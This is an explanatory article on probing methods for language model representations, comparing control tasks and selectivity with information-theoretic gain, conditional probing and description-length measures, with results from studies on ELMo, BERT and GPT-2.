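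The linear probes were substantially better than the MLPs at recognising singular proper nouns. The MLPs often mislabelled these nouns as plural when they ended in "s", as with "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", "Operations" in "Cara Operations Co." and "Dataproducts". The treebank treats each of these words as part of a singular name.

Hewitt and Liang hypothesise that these errors may occur because the MLP is flexible enough to combine two separate signals in the vectors, one that a word looks plural and another that it is a proper noun, into "plural proper noun", even if ELMo itself makes no such combination. If so, the MLP's predictions would misrepresent ELMo in a way that the linear probe's do not. They didn't test this, and other explanations are possible. For instance, the MLP may have memorised some of these words from training sentences that tagged them as plural. Checking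 whether the errors also occur on words that never appeared in training would help distinguish the two explanations.

### ELMo's two layers and the untrained baseline

Several studies, including one by Peters and colleagues, had found that probes tag words more accurately from ELMo's first contextual layer than from its second. An obvious explanation is that the first layer represents parts of speech better. Hewitt and Liang proposed another, that the first layer is closer to the input, so a probe can more easily identify each word and use that to guess its tag.

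They trained default probes on both layers and on a random-representation baseline called Proj0. For Proj0, they fed the vectors from ELMo's bottom layer, which depend only on a word's spelling, into an LSTM with random weights. The LSTM has learned nothing from context, but its input vectors come from the trained ELMo and may already group similar words together. This may partly explain why Proj0 is such a strong baseline. An MLP probe reached 97.1 per cent on it, compared with 93.8 per cent on the fully untrained networks in Zhang and Bowman's experiments.

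Hewitt and Liang report accuracy and selectivity, and subtracting one from the other gives the control accuracy in the table.

| Probe | Representation | Tagging | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Untrained baseline | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| Linear | ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear | ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| MLP | Untrained baseline | 97.1 | 95.5 | 1.6 |
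| MLP | ELMo, layer 1 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP | ELMo, layer 2 | 97.0 | 88.2 | 8.8 |

Compared with the baseline, part-of-speech accuracy on ELMo's second layer is only 0.3 points higher with a linear probe and 0.1 points lower with an MLP. The control accuracies show that probes are less able to recognise words from the second layer than from the baseline. Hewitt and Liang conclude that probes on the second layer must reach similar part-of-speech accuracy by relying on something that ELMo learned.

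This argument is reasonable, and it deals with the problem that subtracting an untrained baseline can hide learned structure. However, it does not show what the learned structure is, and that structure may not involve context.

With the linear probe, the second trained layer's selectivity is 5.4 points higher than the first's, but its tagging accuracy is 0.6 points lower. The whole gain in selectivity comes from a 6.0-point drop in accuracy on the control task. Selectivity would rise in the same way if the second layer had merely lost some information about which word is which, without gaining any about grammar.

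Under both Hewitt and Liang's reading and this alternative, word identity is harder to recover from the second layer, and a probe there probably depends less on it. It is still unknown whether the second layer has better information about parts of speech apart from word identity, and selectivity can't show this. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* says only that the result raises the question of which layer is better, and Hewitt's post, *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, adds that the result is consistent with the word-identity explanation but "does not confirm" it.

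Zhang and Bowman's results on untrained networks give some independent support to that explanation. Probes scored 93.8 per cent on the first layer of an untrained LSTM and 90.3 on the second. Neither layer had learned any grammar, so probes can score higher on the first layer just because words are easier to recognise there. On Zhang and Bowman's trained bidirectional language models, the kind of network most like ELMo, probes did about equally well on both layers. With the largest training set, they scored 96.7 per cent on the first and 96.9 on the second.

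### The layers on dependency edges

The dependency results follow the same pattern less closely.

| Probe | Representation | Dependency edges | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilinear | Untrained baseline | 79.9 | 84.2 | −4.3 |
| Bilinear | ELMo, layer 1 | 89.7 | 83.0 | 6.7 |
| Bilinear | ELMo, layer 2 | 84.5 | 78.3 | 6.2 |
| MLP | Untrained baseline | 86.5 | 95.5 | −9.0 |
| MLP | ELMo, layer 1 | 92.5 | 93.5 | −1.0 |
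| MLP | ELMo, layer 2 | 89.5 | 88.1 | 1.4 |

Hewitt and Liang write that probes on the second layer are strikingly more selective, and that this is "consistent across all probes" on both tasks. The bilinear probe is an exception, with a selectivity of 6.2 on the second layer and 6.7 on the first, though the difference is too small to count as a reversal. The default bilinear probe on the first layer scores 89.0 in one of their tables and 89.7 in the other, presumably because they trained it more than once, so gaps of half a point may be noise. Still, the bilinear probe clearly doesn't show the large second-layer advantage found on tagging.

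The bilinear probe's accuracy on real dependency edges falls by 5.2 points from the first layer to the second, slightly more than the 4.7 points it loses on the control. Both scores may drop together because finding a word's parent depends so heavily on knowing the word. If not, some information about the tree must have become harder for a bilinear probe to extract.

The gap between the untrained baseline and ELMo's first layer is much easier to interpret. The bilinear probe does about equally well on the control task with both (84.2 and 83.0), but its accuracy at finding the correct parent is 9.8 points higher with ELMo. Differences in memorising can't account for that, so ELMo must have learned something about dependency structure. A rise in selectivity is strong evidence of learned structure when it comes from higher accuracy on the real task, as it does here, but weak evidence when it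 comes from lower accuracy on the control task.

### Supplying the word to the probe

Researchers have since compared ELMo's layers in other ways, such as by description length, the number of bits needed to transmit the labels together with the probe. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Liang and colleagues, 2021) tested the word-identity explanation most directly, by giving the probe the word itself so that no layer had an advantage from making words easy to recognise.

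Their method trains two linear probes. One receives a word's vector from ELMo's bottom layer, which ignores context, followed by zeros. The other receives the same vector followed by the word's representation from the layer under study. The difference between the two probes' scores measures what the layer adds beyond the word itself. They compared this with the usual procedure, which trains a separate probe on each representation and subtracts the scores. Each score measures, in bits, how much the representation reduces a linear probe's uncertainty about the label.

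| Property | Usual method, layer 1 | Usual method, layer 2 | Word supplied, layer 1 | Word supplied, layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 17 tags | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Part of speech, detailed English tags | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Name of the dependency relation | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |

When the probe was given the word, the first layer's lead shrank from 0.04 bits to 0.02 on the 17 tags and to 0.01 on the detailed tags. Word identity therefore explains a good part of the lead, as Hewitt and Liang had suspected, but the exact share can't be calculated from figures rounded to two decimals. The second layer still did not overtake the first. Its higher selectivity reflects a loss of word identity, and it has about as much other information about parts of speech as the first layer, or slightly less.

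The first layer kept most of its lead on the names of dependency relations, such as subject or object. This fits the bilinear results, in which the second layer did worse on both real syntax and the control.

Hewitt and colleagues found a similar effect in RoBERTa, a network with twelve contextual layers. Under the usual method, information about parts of speech seemed to fade in the later layers. When the probe was also given the word itself, this information lasted much deeper into the network, and only what the word alone could provide had faded.

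### The same tests on later language models

Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, repeated the comparison of probes on 25 language models, from BERT Base with 110 million parameters to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. Using texts in six languages, they trained probes to predict a word's inflection, such as plural or past tense, and its lexeme, the dictionary word behind it, such as "walk" for "walked". For the control, they gave every distinct word form a random class. Their MLP probe had 64 hidden units, compared with 1,000 in Hewitt and Liang's default probes.

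Linear probes were again more selective on average, for both properties and at all depths. The difference was consistent for lexemes but varied a lot for inflection, where the two kinds of probe were sometimes equally selective. So Hewitt and Liang's main contrast also appears in models other than ELMo and with smaller probes, but its size depends on the property and the model.

The models also lost word identity with depth. In English, linear probes predicted the lexeme with 80 to 100 per cent accuracy in the early layers and did worse in later ones, while accuracy on inflection stayed near 90 to 100 per cent throughout. Lexeme accuracy fell most steeply in Turkish, from 95 to 25 per cent. Li and Subramani point out that there are far more lexemes than inflections to choose from and that rare words cause most of the errors, so part of the contrast between lexeme and inflection accuracy may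 arise because lexemes are harder to predict. But the task is the same at every layer, so its difficulty alone would not make accuracy fall with depth.

Selectivity was between 40 and 60 points for inflection but close to zero for lexemes, even in early layers where accuracy on lexemes was high. Li and Subramani take this as a sign that surface correlations produce most of that accuracy. A simpler explanation is that the real task closely resembles its control. "Walked" nearly always belongs to "walk", so a probe can learn lexemes by storing one answer for each word form, which is also what the control task requires. A probe might therefore show little selectivity for lexemes even if the network represented them perfectly.

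## What are the strongest objections to control tasks?

The most serious objection to control tasks is that they rest on a false distinction. Hewitt and Liang designed them to test whether a probe finds structure in a representation or just learns the task. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues replied that there is no difference between the two, so researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train. This is right if the aim of probing is to measure how much information a representation contains, but not if the aim is to find out how easily a probe can extract that information, which is what most probing studies need to know. Later papers raised narrower doubts about whether control tasks differ from the alternative Pimentel and colleagues proposed, and whether control accuracy measures the probe at all.

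### Probing as a measurement of information

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. If a property $T$ takes the value $t$ with probability $p(t)$, its entropy is

$$H(T) = -\sum_t p(t)\log_2 p(t)$$

Suppose that "play" is a noun half the time and a verb half the time. Its tag then has an entropy of 1 bit, the uncertainty of a coin toss. The conditional entropy $H(T \mid R)$ is the average uncertainty that remains for someone who has seen the representation $R$. The mutual information between the two is the reduction in uncertainty:

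$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

If the vector for each occurrence of "play" determines whether it is a noun or a verb, no uncertainty remains and the mutual information is 1 bit.

Nobody knows the true probabilities, so researchers have to estimate this quantity with a probe. A probe gives each tag a probability, and its cross-entropy $H_q(T \mid R)$ is the average of $-\log_2$ of the probability it gave to the correct tag. The cross-entropy equals the true conditional entropy plus a penalty, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. The penalty is never negative, so

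$$I(T;R) \ge H(T) - H_q(T \mid R)$$

In the "play" example, a linear probe that always gives the correct tag a probability of 80 per cent has a cross-entropy of 0.32 bits, which shows that the representation holds at least 0.68 bits about the tag. An MLP probe that gives it 90 per cent raises the lower bound to 0.85 bits. On this view, the MLP gives a better estimate of the same fixed quantity, and learning more of the task is not a fault. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that limiting a probe's complexity only makes the estimate worse.

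### Why a representation cannot hold more than the sentence

The data-processing inequality states that processing data cannot add information. For any function $f$,

$$I(T; f(X)) \le I(T;X)$$

because anyone who has $X$ can compute $f(X)$. A network computes its representation $R$ from the sentence $S$, so $R$ cannot hold more information about parts of speech than $S$ does.

It cannot hold less either, provided that no two sentences have the same representation. In that case some function $g$ recovers the sentence from $R$, where $R$ stands for the vectors of all the words in the sentence together. Applying the inequality twice gives

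$$I(T;S) \ge I(T;R) \ge I(T;g(R)) = I(T;S)$$

The first and last terms are the same, so all of them are equal. The representation holds exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does, and a researcher knows this before training any probe. Pimentel and colleagues accept that looking for syntax in representations is therefore "nonsensical" if probing means estimating mutual information.

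They assumed that representations are unique because two vectors are extremely unlikely to be exactly the same. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, later proved a version of this for decoder-only transformers, which predict each token from the ones before it. If such a network is randomly initialised and then trained for any finite number of ordinary steps, two different texts have different vectors at their last token with probability one. They also compared the vectors of 100,000 texts, about 5 billion pairs, in several models and found no two that were the same. The proof does not cover BERT and ELMo, which are not decoder-only transformers, but it makes the assumption more credible.

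The proof also applies to untrained networks. An untrained transformer therefore holds as much information about grammar as a trained one, so mutual information cannot show what a network has learned. Zhang and Bowman's comparison of trained and untrained networks would be pointless if they wanted to measure mutual information.

The equality does not always hold for the vector of a single word, which is what a tagging probe receives. In a decoder-only network, the vector for "man" is the same in "The old man laughed" and "The old man the boats", although "man" is a noun in the first sentence and a verb in the second. This is because the network computes the vector before it reaches the words that show which it is. The vector therefore lacks some information about the tag, which no probe can recover from it, however powerful.

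### Are random labels an unfair test?

Pimentel and colleagues also object to the control task itself. Every word has one random label, so the task has no ambiguity and is unlike natural language. They point out that a lookup table with no learned parameters solves it as well as anything can, but this is not a flaw in a task designed to measure memorisation.

The missing ambiguity matters more, because selectivity is then the difference between scores on two tasks of different difficulty. For tagging, the gap in difficulty is fairly small. Pimentel and colleagues estimate that English tags have an entropy of 3.61 bits, of which only 0.26 bits remain once the word is known. For dependency relation labels, 1.01 of 4.48 bits remain. Their method tends to underestimate the remaining entropy, so the true ambiguity is probably higher. The mismatch distorts comparisons between tasks much more than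 comparisons between probes, because it affects every probe on the same task.

Another objection is that choosing probes by selectivity penalises memorisation, even though knowing a language includes memorising words. However, selectivity penalises the probe's ability to memorise, not what the network has memorised. If a network has learned which words are determiners and gives them similar vectors, the real task becomes easier and the random one does not, so selectivity rises. The objection is stronger for properties that any learner has to store word by word, such as lexemes, for which Li and Subramani found almost no selectivity even where probes were accurate.

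Pimentel and colleagues also dispute Hewitt and Liang's example of MLP probes that mislabel singular names such as "Systems" as plural. They argue that a more accurate probe makes fewer errors overall and is therefore less likely to mislead. But the MLP's lead on tagging was only 0.1 points. Accuracy measures agreement with the treebank's annotators, so a more accurate probe can still give a less faithful picture of ELMo.

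### Control functions and gain

As an alternative, Pimentel and colleagues propose the control function, which leaves the labels alone and removes information from the representation. Their control functions first map a contextual vector to the word it stands for, then look up a fixed vector for that word. The result identifies the word but contains nothing about its context. The gain from a control function $c$ is

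$$G(T,R,c) = I(T;R) - I(T;c(R)) = H(T \mid c(R)) - H(T \mid R)$$

It measures how much more the full representation shows about the tag than the word alone does. In practice, researchers train one probe on the contextual vectors and another on the fixed vectors, then subtract the first probe's cross-entropy from the second's.

Pimentel and colleagues tested this on multilingual BERT, using treebanks in eleven languages. One control function returned fastText vectors, which are trained on large amounts of text and take account of spelling. The other returned "one-hot" vectors, which identify the word but give the probe no other information about it. For each estimate, they trained 50 MLP probes with different settings and kept the one with the lowest validation loss. The table gives results for six languages in bits. Lower cross-entropy means less remaining uncertainty.

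| Language | Tag entropy | Left with BERT | Left with fastText | Left with one-hot | Gain over fastText, tags | Gain over fastText, dependency labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3.61 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| Korean | 3.04 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 1.15 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| Czech | 3.33 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| Basque | 3.17 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.80 | −0.06 | 0.13 |
| Tamil | 3.15 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 1.57 | −0.11 | 0.06 |
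| Turkish | 3.03 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.88 | −0.13 | 0.05 |

On tagging, BERT improved on fastText in only five of the eleven languages, by at most 9 per cent of the tag entropy. On dependency labels it improved in all eleven, by 12 per cent in English and less elsewhere. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that tagging depends mostly on words rather than context, which makes it a poor test of contextual representations.

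These results also show the limits of their theory. True gain cannot be negative, because removing information from a representation cannot make it more informative. Pimentel and colleagues explain that the negative estimates arose because the probes had too little training data to approximate the best possible function. Both kinds of fixed vector identify the word, so they hold the same information about its tag, and under the theory a probe should be equally uncertain with either. In Tamil, however, a probe was left with 0.47 bits of uncertainty from fastText and 1.57 from one-hot vectors. The difference arises because fastText places related words close together, so a probe can learn their tags from few examples.

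A different drawback is that, with perfect probes, gain would be the same for every network with unique representations. It would equal the information that the rest of the sentence adds about a word's tag, which is a property of the language, such as English or Tamil.

### Presence or ease of extraction

Hewitt and colleagues answered this argument in their 2021 paper on conditional probing. They accept the mathematics but conclude that probing does not aim to estimate mutual information. Their example is a document and an encrypted copy of it. Both hold the same information about the document's topic, because mutual information does not take into account the work needed to break the code, but the plain text is far more useful to a reader. Similarly, a network does useful work when it turns a sentence into vectors from which a simple probe can read the grammar.

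The method that Nikolaou and colleagues use to recover texts illustrates this distinction. It rebuilds a text from left to right by trying candidate tokens, running the network on each and keeping the one whose vector matches. On GPT-2 Small, an early language model, it recovered every token of 100 texts, each 20 tokens long, in 28 seconds on average. The same search without guidance about which tokens to try first took over an hour. The vectors contained the information, but retrieving it required running the whole network repeatedly, which an ordinary probe cannot do. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) likewise treats it as settled that a unique answer exists and focuses on the difficulty of computing it efficiently.

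Pimentel and colleagues themselves acknowledged that BERT may make syntax easier to extract, and they urged researchers to define ease of extraction properly. They warned against defining it by the number of layers in a probe, because an MLP with a single hidden layer can approximate any function if that layer is large enough. Their warning is a fair criticism of any study that calls a property "encoded" because a small probe found it, without explaining why that kind of probe is the right standard.

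A year later, two members of the team, Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), wrote in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* that the earlier analysis had considered only the limit of unlimited data, where pre-trained representations would serve no purpose. They proposed measuring how much information a learner can extract from a given number of labelled examples, a quantity that processing can increase. In their experiments, tags were much harder to learn from random word vectors than from fastText, although the difference shrank as the training data grew.

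So the argument from mutual information refutes only the claim that high selectivity shows a representation to contain information that another lacks. It does not show that the most accurate probe is best for comparing representations, since a perfect probe would give the same result for all of them. Recent work aims to study how easily information can be extracted, or something close to it. *Before the Choice* (2026), for example, describes its goal as finding how a network organises and potentially uses existing information, rather than whether it holds anything absent from the input. Selectivity serves this aim, but only for a given probe and amount of training data.

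### Are control tasks and control functions equivalent?

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, argued that the two sides were closer than they seemed. They began by defending Hewitt and Liang's question. A probe's cross-entropy can be written as

$$H_q(T \mid R) = H(T) - I(T;R) + \mathrm{KL}_T$$

where $\mathrm{KL}_T$ measures how badly the probe fits the true tag probabilities. A probe can therefore have a low loss because the representation is informative or because the probe has learned the task well. The two explanations can both be true, but they are different terms in the equation, so the question is not empty.

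They then measured selectivity in cross-entropy instead of accuracy, as the control loss minus the real loss. Writing $C$ for the control label, this difference is

$$I(T;R) - I(C;R) + \mathrm{KL}_C - \mathrm{KL}_T + H(C) - H(T)$$

The two entropies at the end are constants. If the control labels are independent of the representation, $I(C;R)$ is zero, which leaves $I(T;R)$ plus the difference between two KL terms. The estimated gain from a control function has the same form if the function destroys all information about the tag. If the real-task probes also have the same settings and fit equally well, the two measures differ only by terms that depend on the label distributions and the method of randomising. Under these conditions, randomising the labels and randomising the representation should lead researchers to prefer the same probes.

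The independence condition, however, holds for label shuffling but not for Hewitt and Liang's control tasks. In those tasks, a vector that identifies the word determines its label completely, so $I(C;R)$ equals $H(C)$ instead of zero. The other condition does not hold for Pimentel and colleagues' control functions, which by design keep the word and with it most of the information about its tag.

Putting $I(C;R) = H(C)$ into the formula gives a more useful result for real control tasks:

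$$\text{selectivity in bits} = \mathrm{KL}_C - \mathrm{KL}_T - H(T \mid R)$$

The last term is the same for every probe on a given representation, so selectivity compares how badly a probe fits the random labels with how badly it fits the real ones. Zhu and Rudzicz treat the KL terms as measurement error, but for a control task they are what the researcher wants to measure. A perfect probe fits both tasks exactly, so its selectivity is zero or slightly negative. The two criteria can therefore disagree, since that same probe gives the best estimate of mutual information.

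Zhu and Rudzicz tested their claim on part-of-speech tagging from multilingual BERT in English, French and Spanish, with more than 10,000 combinations of probe settings. They ranked the probes by selectivity and by gain, then calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. For comparison, they correlated accuracy with cross-entropy under each kind of control.

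| Language | Selectivity and gain | Control task, accuracy and cross-entropy | Control function, accuracy and cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| French | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Spanish | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.13 |

They describe the two criteria as highly correlated because the correlations in the first column are about as high as those in the others, which they call strong baselines. But all nine correlations are close to zero. Switching between accuracy and cross-entropy changes the ranking about as much as changing both the control and the measure, and the rankings don't agree well in either case. Belinkov's review reports that the two criteria are almost equivalent "both theoretically and empirically", which overstates both the theoretical and the empirical case.

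The two criteria did agree on the broader trends in the experiments. By both, stopping training before 24,000 steps could make probes worse, a little weight decay helped, and smaller probes were usually better. But without weight decay, MLPs with one hidden layer of 40 to 80 units beat linear probes on both criteria, which weakens Hewitt and Liang's advice to prefer linear probes by default.

### Control accuracy depends on the network too

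Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, found a different problem when they tried to probe without a separate classifier. They gave GPT-2 a sentence followed by the word to be tagged, and added a new symbol to its vocabulary for each tag. They took the symbol that the model rated most likely to come next as its answer. To steer the model towards the task, they trained a prefix of 200 vectors that come before the text but don't correspond to actual words.

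They compared this method with an MLP probe and a linear probe, on real and control tags, using ordinary GPT-2 and a copy with random weights.

| Method | Trained GPT-2, real tags | Trained GPT-2, control | Selectivity | Random GPT-2, real tags | Random GPT-2, control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 19.80 | 13.14 | 7.66 | 5.48 |
| MLP probe | 94.01 | 69.58 | 24.43 | 47.89 | 45.71 | 2.18 |
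| Linear probe | 89.56 | 48.75 | 40.81 | 38.84 | 35.76 | 3.08 |

The two standard checks gave conflicting results for prompting. On the random network, it scored barely above the 12.58 per cent from always guessing the most common tag, which suggests that it learns very little by itself. But on the trained network, it had the highest control accuracy and the lowest selectivity of the three methods. Li and colleagues traced the conflict to the assumption that only the probe determines control accuracy. If that were true, control accuracy would not depend on the network, but all three methods did worse on the control task when the network was random, and prompting fell from 74.48 to 7.66 per cent.

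This refutes the idea that control accuracy measures only the probe's capacity, but it does not refute selectivity, which Hewitt and Liang defined for a probe and a representation together. Their comparison of ELMo's two layers relied on control accuracy varying with the representation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* also allows for this variation, describing control performance as a baseline for extracting random patterns "from the representation".

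Selectivity also separated the trained network from the random one for every method, at between 20 and 41 points on the trained GPT-2 and no more than 5.5 on the random copy. Even the 5.48 for prompting is weak evidence of learning. The most common real tag covers 12.58 per cent of words and the most common control label covers 6.58 per cent, so always guessing the most common label would give a selectivity of 6 points.

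The claim that prompting learns little by itself is harder to defend. The prefix acts on the computation inside GPT-2, so the network's own layers help to classify the words. Layers with random weights may be of little use to the prefix, so its poor score with them does not show what it can learn in a trained network. In the trained network, it learned arbitrary labels well enough to get three-quarters of the test words right. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the prefix has trained parameters and might learn the task, and suggest that its close connection to the network's layers may explain the result.

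Their comparison of the two ordinary probes has a related weakness, because the linear probe received only GPT-2's last layer, while the MLP received a learned mixture of all twelve. Words may be harder to recognise from the last layer alone, so the linear probe's lower control accuracy may be partly due to its input rather than its simplicity. Researchers can attribute a difference in selectivity to the probes only if both receive the same representation.

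## Which other measures separate structure from memorisation?

Selectivity compares two accuracies, which don't show how much data or how large a probe was needed to reach them. Other measures account for these factors or remove the advantage a probe gains from recognising words. Description length counts the bits needed to transmit the labels, including the bits needed to encode the probe. Pareto probing plots each probe's accuracy against its capacity to memorise. Conditional probing gives the probe the word and measures how much usable information the representation adds.

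### Sending the labels as a message

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, treat probing as a problem of communication. A sender has the representations and their correct labels, a receiver has only the representations, and the sender must transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. If both people already have a probe that gives label $y_i$ the probability $p(y_i \mid h_i)$, the message takes

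$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 p(y_i \mid h_i)$$

bits. This is the probe's total cross-entropy, so a probe that predicts well also compresses well. Without a probe, the sender can use a uniform code, which spends $\log_2 K$ bits on each label when there are $K$ to choose from. For 45 tags and the 950,028 tokens in the Penn Treebank's training sentences, that comes to about 5.2 million bits.

The receiver doesn't start with a trained probe, however, so the message also has to convey what the probe has learned. The message is longer if the probe has memorised its task. One rule about a region of the vector space can label thousands of nouns, but a random label for one word gives no information about any other word, so the sender has to encode each label separately.

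There are two ways to include the cost of the probe. The variational code charges for the weights explicitly. It replaces each exact weight with a range of acceptable values, described by a probability distribution, and its length is

$$L_{\text{var}} = \mathrm{KL}(\beta \,\|\, \alpha) + \text{average of } L(\theta) \text{ for } \theta \text{ drawn from } \beta$$

Here $\alpha$ is the prior, a distribution over weights that both people agree on beforehand, $\beta$ is the distribution after training, and $L(\theta)$ is the number of bits the labels take when the probe has weights $\theta$. The KL term is the number of bits the weights take, the other term is the number the labels take, and training minimises their sum. Suppose that under $\alpha$ a weight is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1. If the probe works well with any value in a range of width 0.5, the weight takes $\log_2(2/0.5)$,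 or 2 bits. If the range is only 0.002 wide, it takes about 10 bits. A weight whose value makes no difference takes no bits. Voita and Titov used a training method that removes units the probe doesn't need.

The online code sends no weights. The two people agree on the probe's design, random starting weights and training procedure, and the sender transmits the labels in blocks. The first block uses the uniform code. Both people then train the same probe on that block, and the sender uses its predictions to encode the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far before each further block. If the blocks end at tokens $t_1 < \dots < t_S = n$, and $\theta_s$ stands for the weights trained on the first $t_s$ tokens, the length is

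$$L_{\text{online}} = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{s=1}^{S-1} \sum_{i=t_s+1}^{t_{s+1}} \log_2 p_{\theta_s}(y_i \mid h_i)$$

Voita and Titov's first block held 0.1 per cent of the data, and each later block roughly doubled the total sent, so they trained ten probes for each code.

### A short calculation

Suppose there are 800 tokens and four possible tags. The uniform code then uses 2 bits per token, or 1,600 bits in total. The table compares a real task with its control. For simplicity, each probe assigns the same probability to every correct label in a block.

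| Tokens sent | Probe trained on | Probability, real task | Bits | Probability, control | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | nothing (uniform code) | 25% | 200 | 25% | 200 |
| 101–200 | 100 tokens | 80% | 32 | 40% | 132 |
| 201–400 | 200 tokens | 90% | 30 | 60% | 147 |
| 401–800 | 400 tokens | 95% | 30 | 90% | 61 |
| **Total** | | | **292** | | **540** |

Suppose that after training on all 800 tokens, both probes give the correct labels a probability of 95 per cent. Sending the labels with either trained probe would take only 59 bits. The remaining 233 bits on the real task and 481 on the control come from learning the labels, so the control took about twice as many bits to learn even though the trained probes are equally good.

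*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) describes this remainder as the area between the learning curve and its final loss, so a simple model is one that a learner acquires quickly. The online code contains no weights, so researchers long had only intuitive grounds for treating the remainder as the size of the trained model. In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) proved that the remainder is, on average, at least as large as a description of the trained network if the network fits its training labels almost perfectly. Linear probes often don't fit their labels that well, and for those probes, treating the remainder as model size still rests on intuition.

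*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) points out that the online code has no explicit penalty for the number of weights. A large probe gets a long code only if it learns slowly. This suits neural networks, because their number of weights is a poor guide to how much they can memorise.

### Real tags and control tags

Voita and Titov used Hewitt and Liang's tagging task and version of ELMo, with the default MLP probe, which has two hidden layers of 1,000 units. The table gives code lengths in thousands of bits (kbits). Layer 0 is ELMo's bottom layer, which depends only on a word's spelling.

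| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real | Accuracy, control | Online code, real | Online code, control | Variational code, real | Variational code, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 | 163 | 267 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 | 85 | 470 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 | 103 | 612 |

On layer 1, the probe's accuracies on the real tags and the control labels are less than six points apart, but the online code for the control labels is more than five times as long. The real tags take about 0.10 bits per token to encode and the control labels 0.54.

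On layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the control task than on the real one, and Voita and Titov say that accuracy gives the wrong answer there. That is too harsh, because vectors without context should do better on a task that ignores context. Unlike accuracy, the code lengths show that a probe needs less information to learn the real tags from these vectors than to learn the control labels.

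The control code can be compared with a plain list of every word type's random label, which takes at most about 244 kbits. The shortest control code in any of Voita and Titov's experiments, on layer 0, was only slightly longer, at 254 kbits. The codes on the contextual layers are much longer, presumably because the probe must also learn to recognise the same word in vectors that vary with context.

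The variational code produced a smaller probe for the real task than for the control task. On layer 1, training cut the two hidden layers from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 for the real tags, but only to 272 and 260 for the control. Hewitt and Liang had found by hand that small hidden layers were enough for tagging, but training with the variational code made that search unnecessary.

*Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026), which probes a time series model, combines the online code with control tasks and sets a stricter test. A selective probe should compress the real labels but need at least about as many bits as the uniform code for the control labels. Voita and Titov's probes would fail this test because they compressed the control labels on layer 1 to about a tenth of the uniform code's length. The test suits controls that shuffle the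 labels, but not controls that give a word the same label each time it occurs.

Description length also separates trained networks from untrained ones more clearly than accuracy does. Voita and Titov replaced all of ELMo's weights above layer 0 with random matrices and tested seven tasks on other collections of text. On tagging, probes of the first contextual layer scored 97.8 per cent on the trained network and 95.7 per cent on the random one, while the online codes were 192 and 294 kbits long. For identifying phrase types, the codes were 570 kbits long for the trained network and 1,081 for the random one.

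The two codes sometimes gave conflicting results. When the task was to decide whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the variational code was slightly longer for the second contextual layer of the trained network than for that of the random network (56.8 against 54.3 kbits), but the online code was shorter (55 against 65 kbits). The variational result depends strongly on the prior, as *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) warns, so the online code is safer when they conflict.

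### Does the probe still need tuning?

Voita and Titov claim that measuring description length removes the need to search for the right probe. They repeated the tagging experiment with ten MLP probes, which had one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units. At layer 0, accuracy was higher on the control task than on the real task with eight of the probes, and lower with the other two. The real tags had a shorter code than the control tags with all ten probes, and the code for the real tags was always shorter at layer 1 than at layer 2.

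The ranking was therefore stable, but the size of the gap varied. On layer 1, the online code for the real tags stayed between 87 and 96 kbits, while the code for the control ranged from 477 to 790 kbits. The smallest probes had the longest control codes because they couldn't memorise enough words. A researcher who reports the ratio between the two codes still has to choose a probe, much as with selectivity. None of the ten settings used a linear probe, so they can't show whether the choice between linear and MLP probes affects the measure.

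The result also depends on the amount of data. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) gives an extreme example in which one representation is the correct label with occasional errors and the other is the raw input. With little data, the noisy label gives a shorter code because the probe has almost nothing to learn. With enough data, the raw input gives a shorter code because the probe can learn the exact rule from it.

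They found a similar reversal on ELMo with the tagging task. With 461 labelled words, layer 0 had the shortest code, at 885 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), against 1,009 for layer 1 and 1,018 for layer 2. With 474,838 words, layer 0 had by far the longest, at 92,403 nats against 52,649 for layer 1 and 65,469 for layer 2. Both rankings are correct, but each holds only for a given number of labels.

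Whitney and colleagues propose fixing a target loss $\varepsilon$ instead. If $L(n)$ is the expected loss of a probe trained on $n$ examples, the surplus description length is

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \max(L(n) - \varepsilon,\, 0)$$

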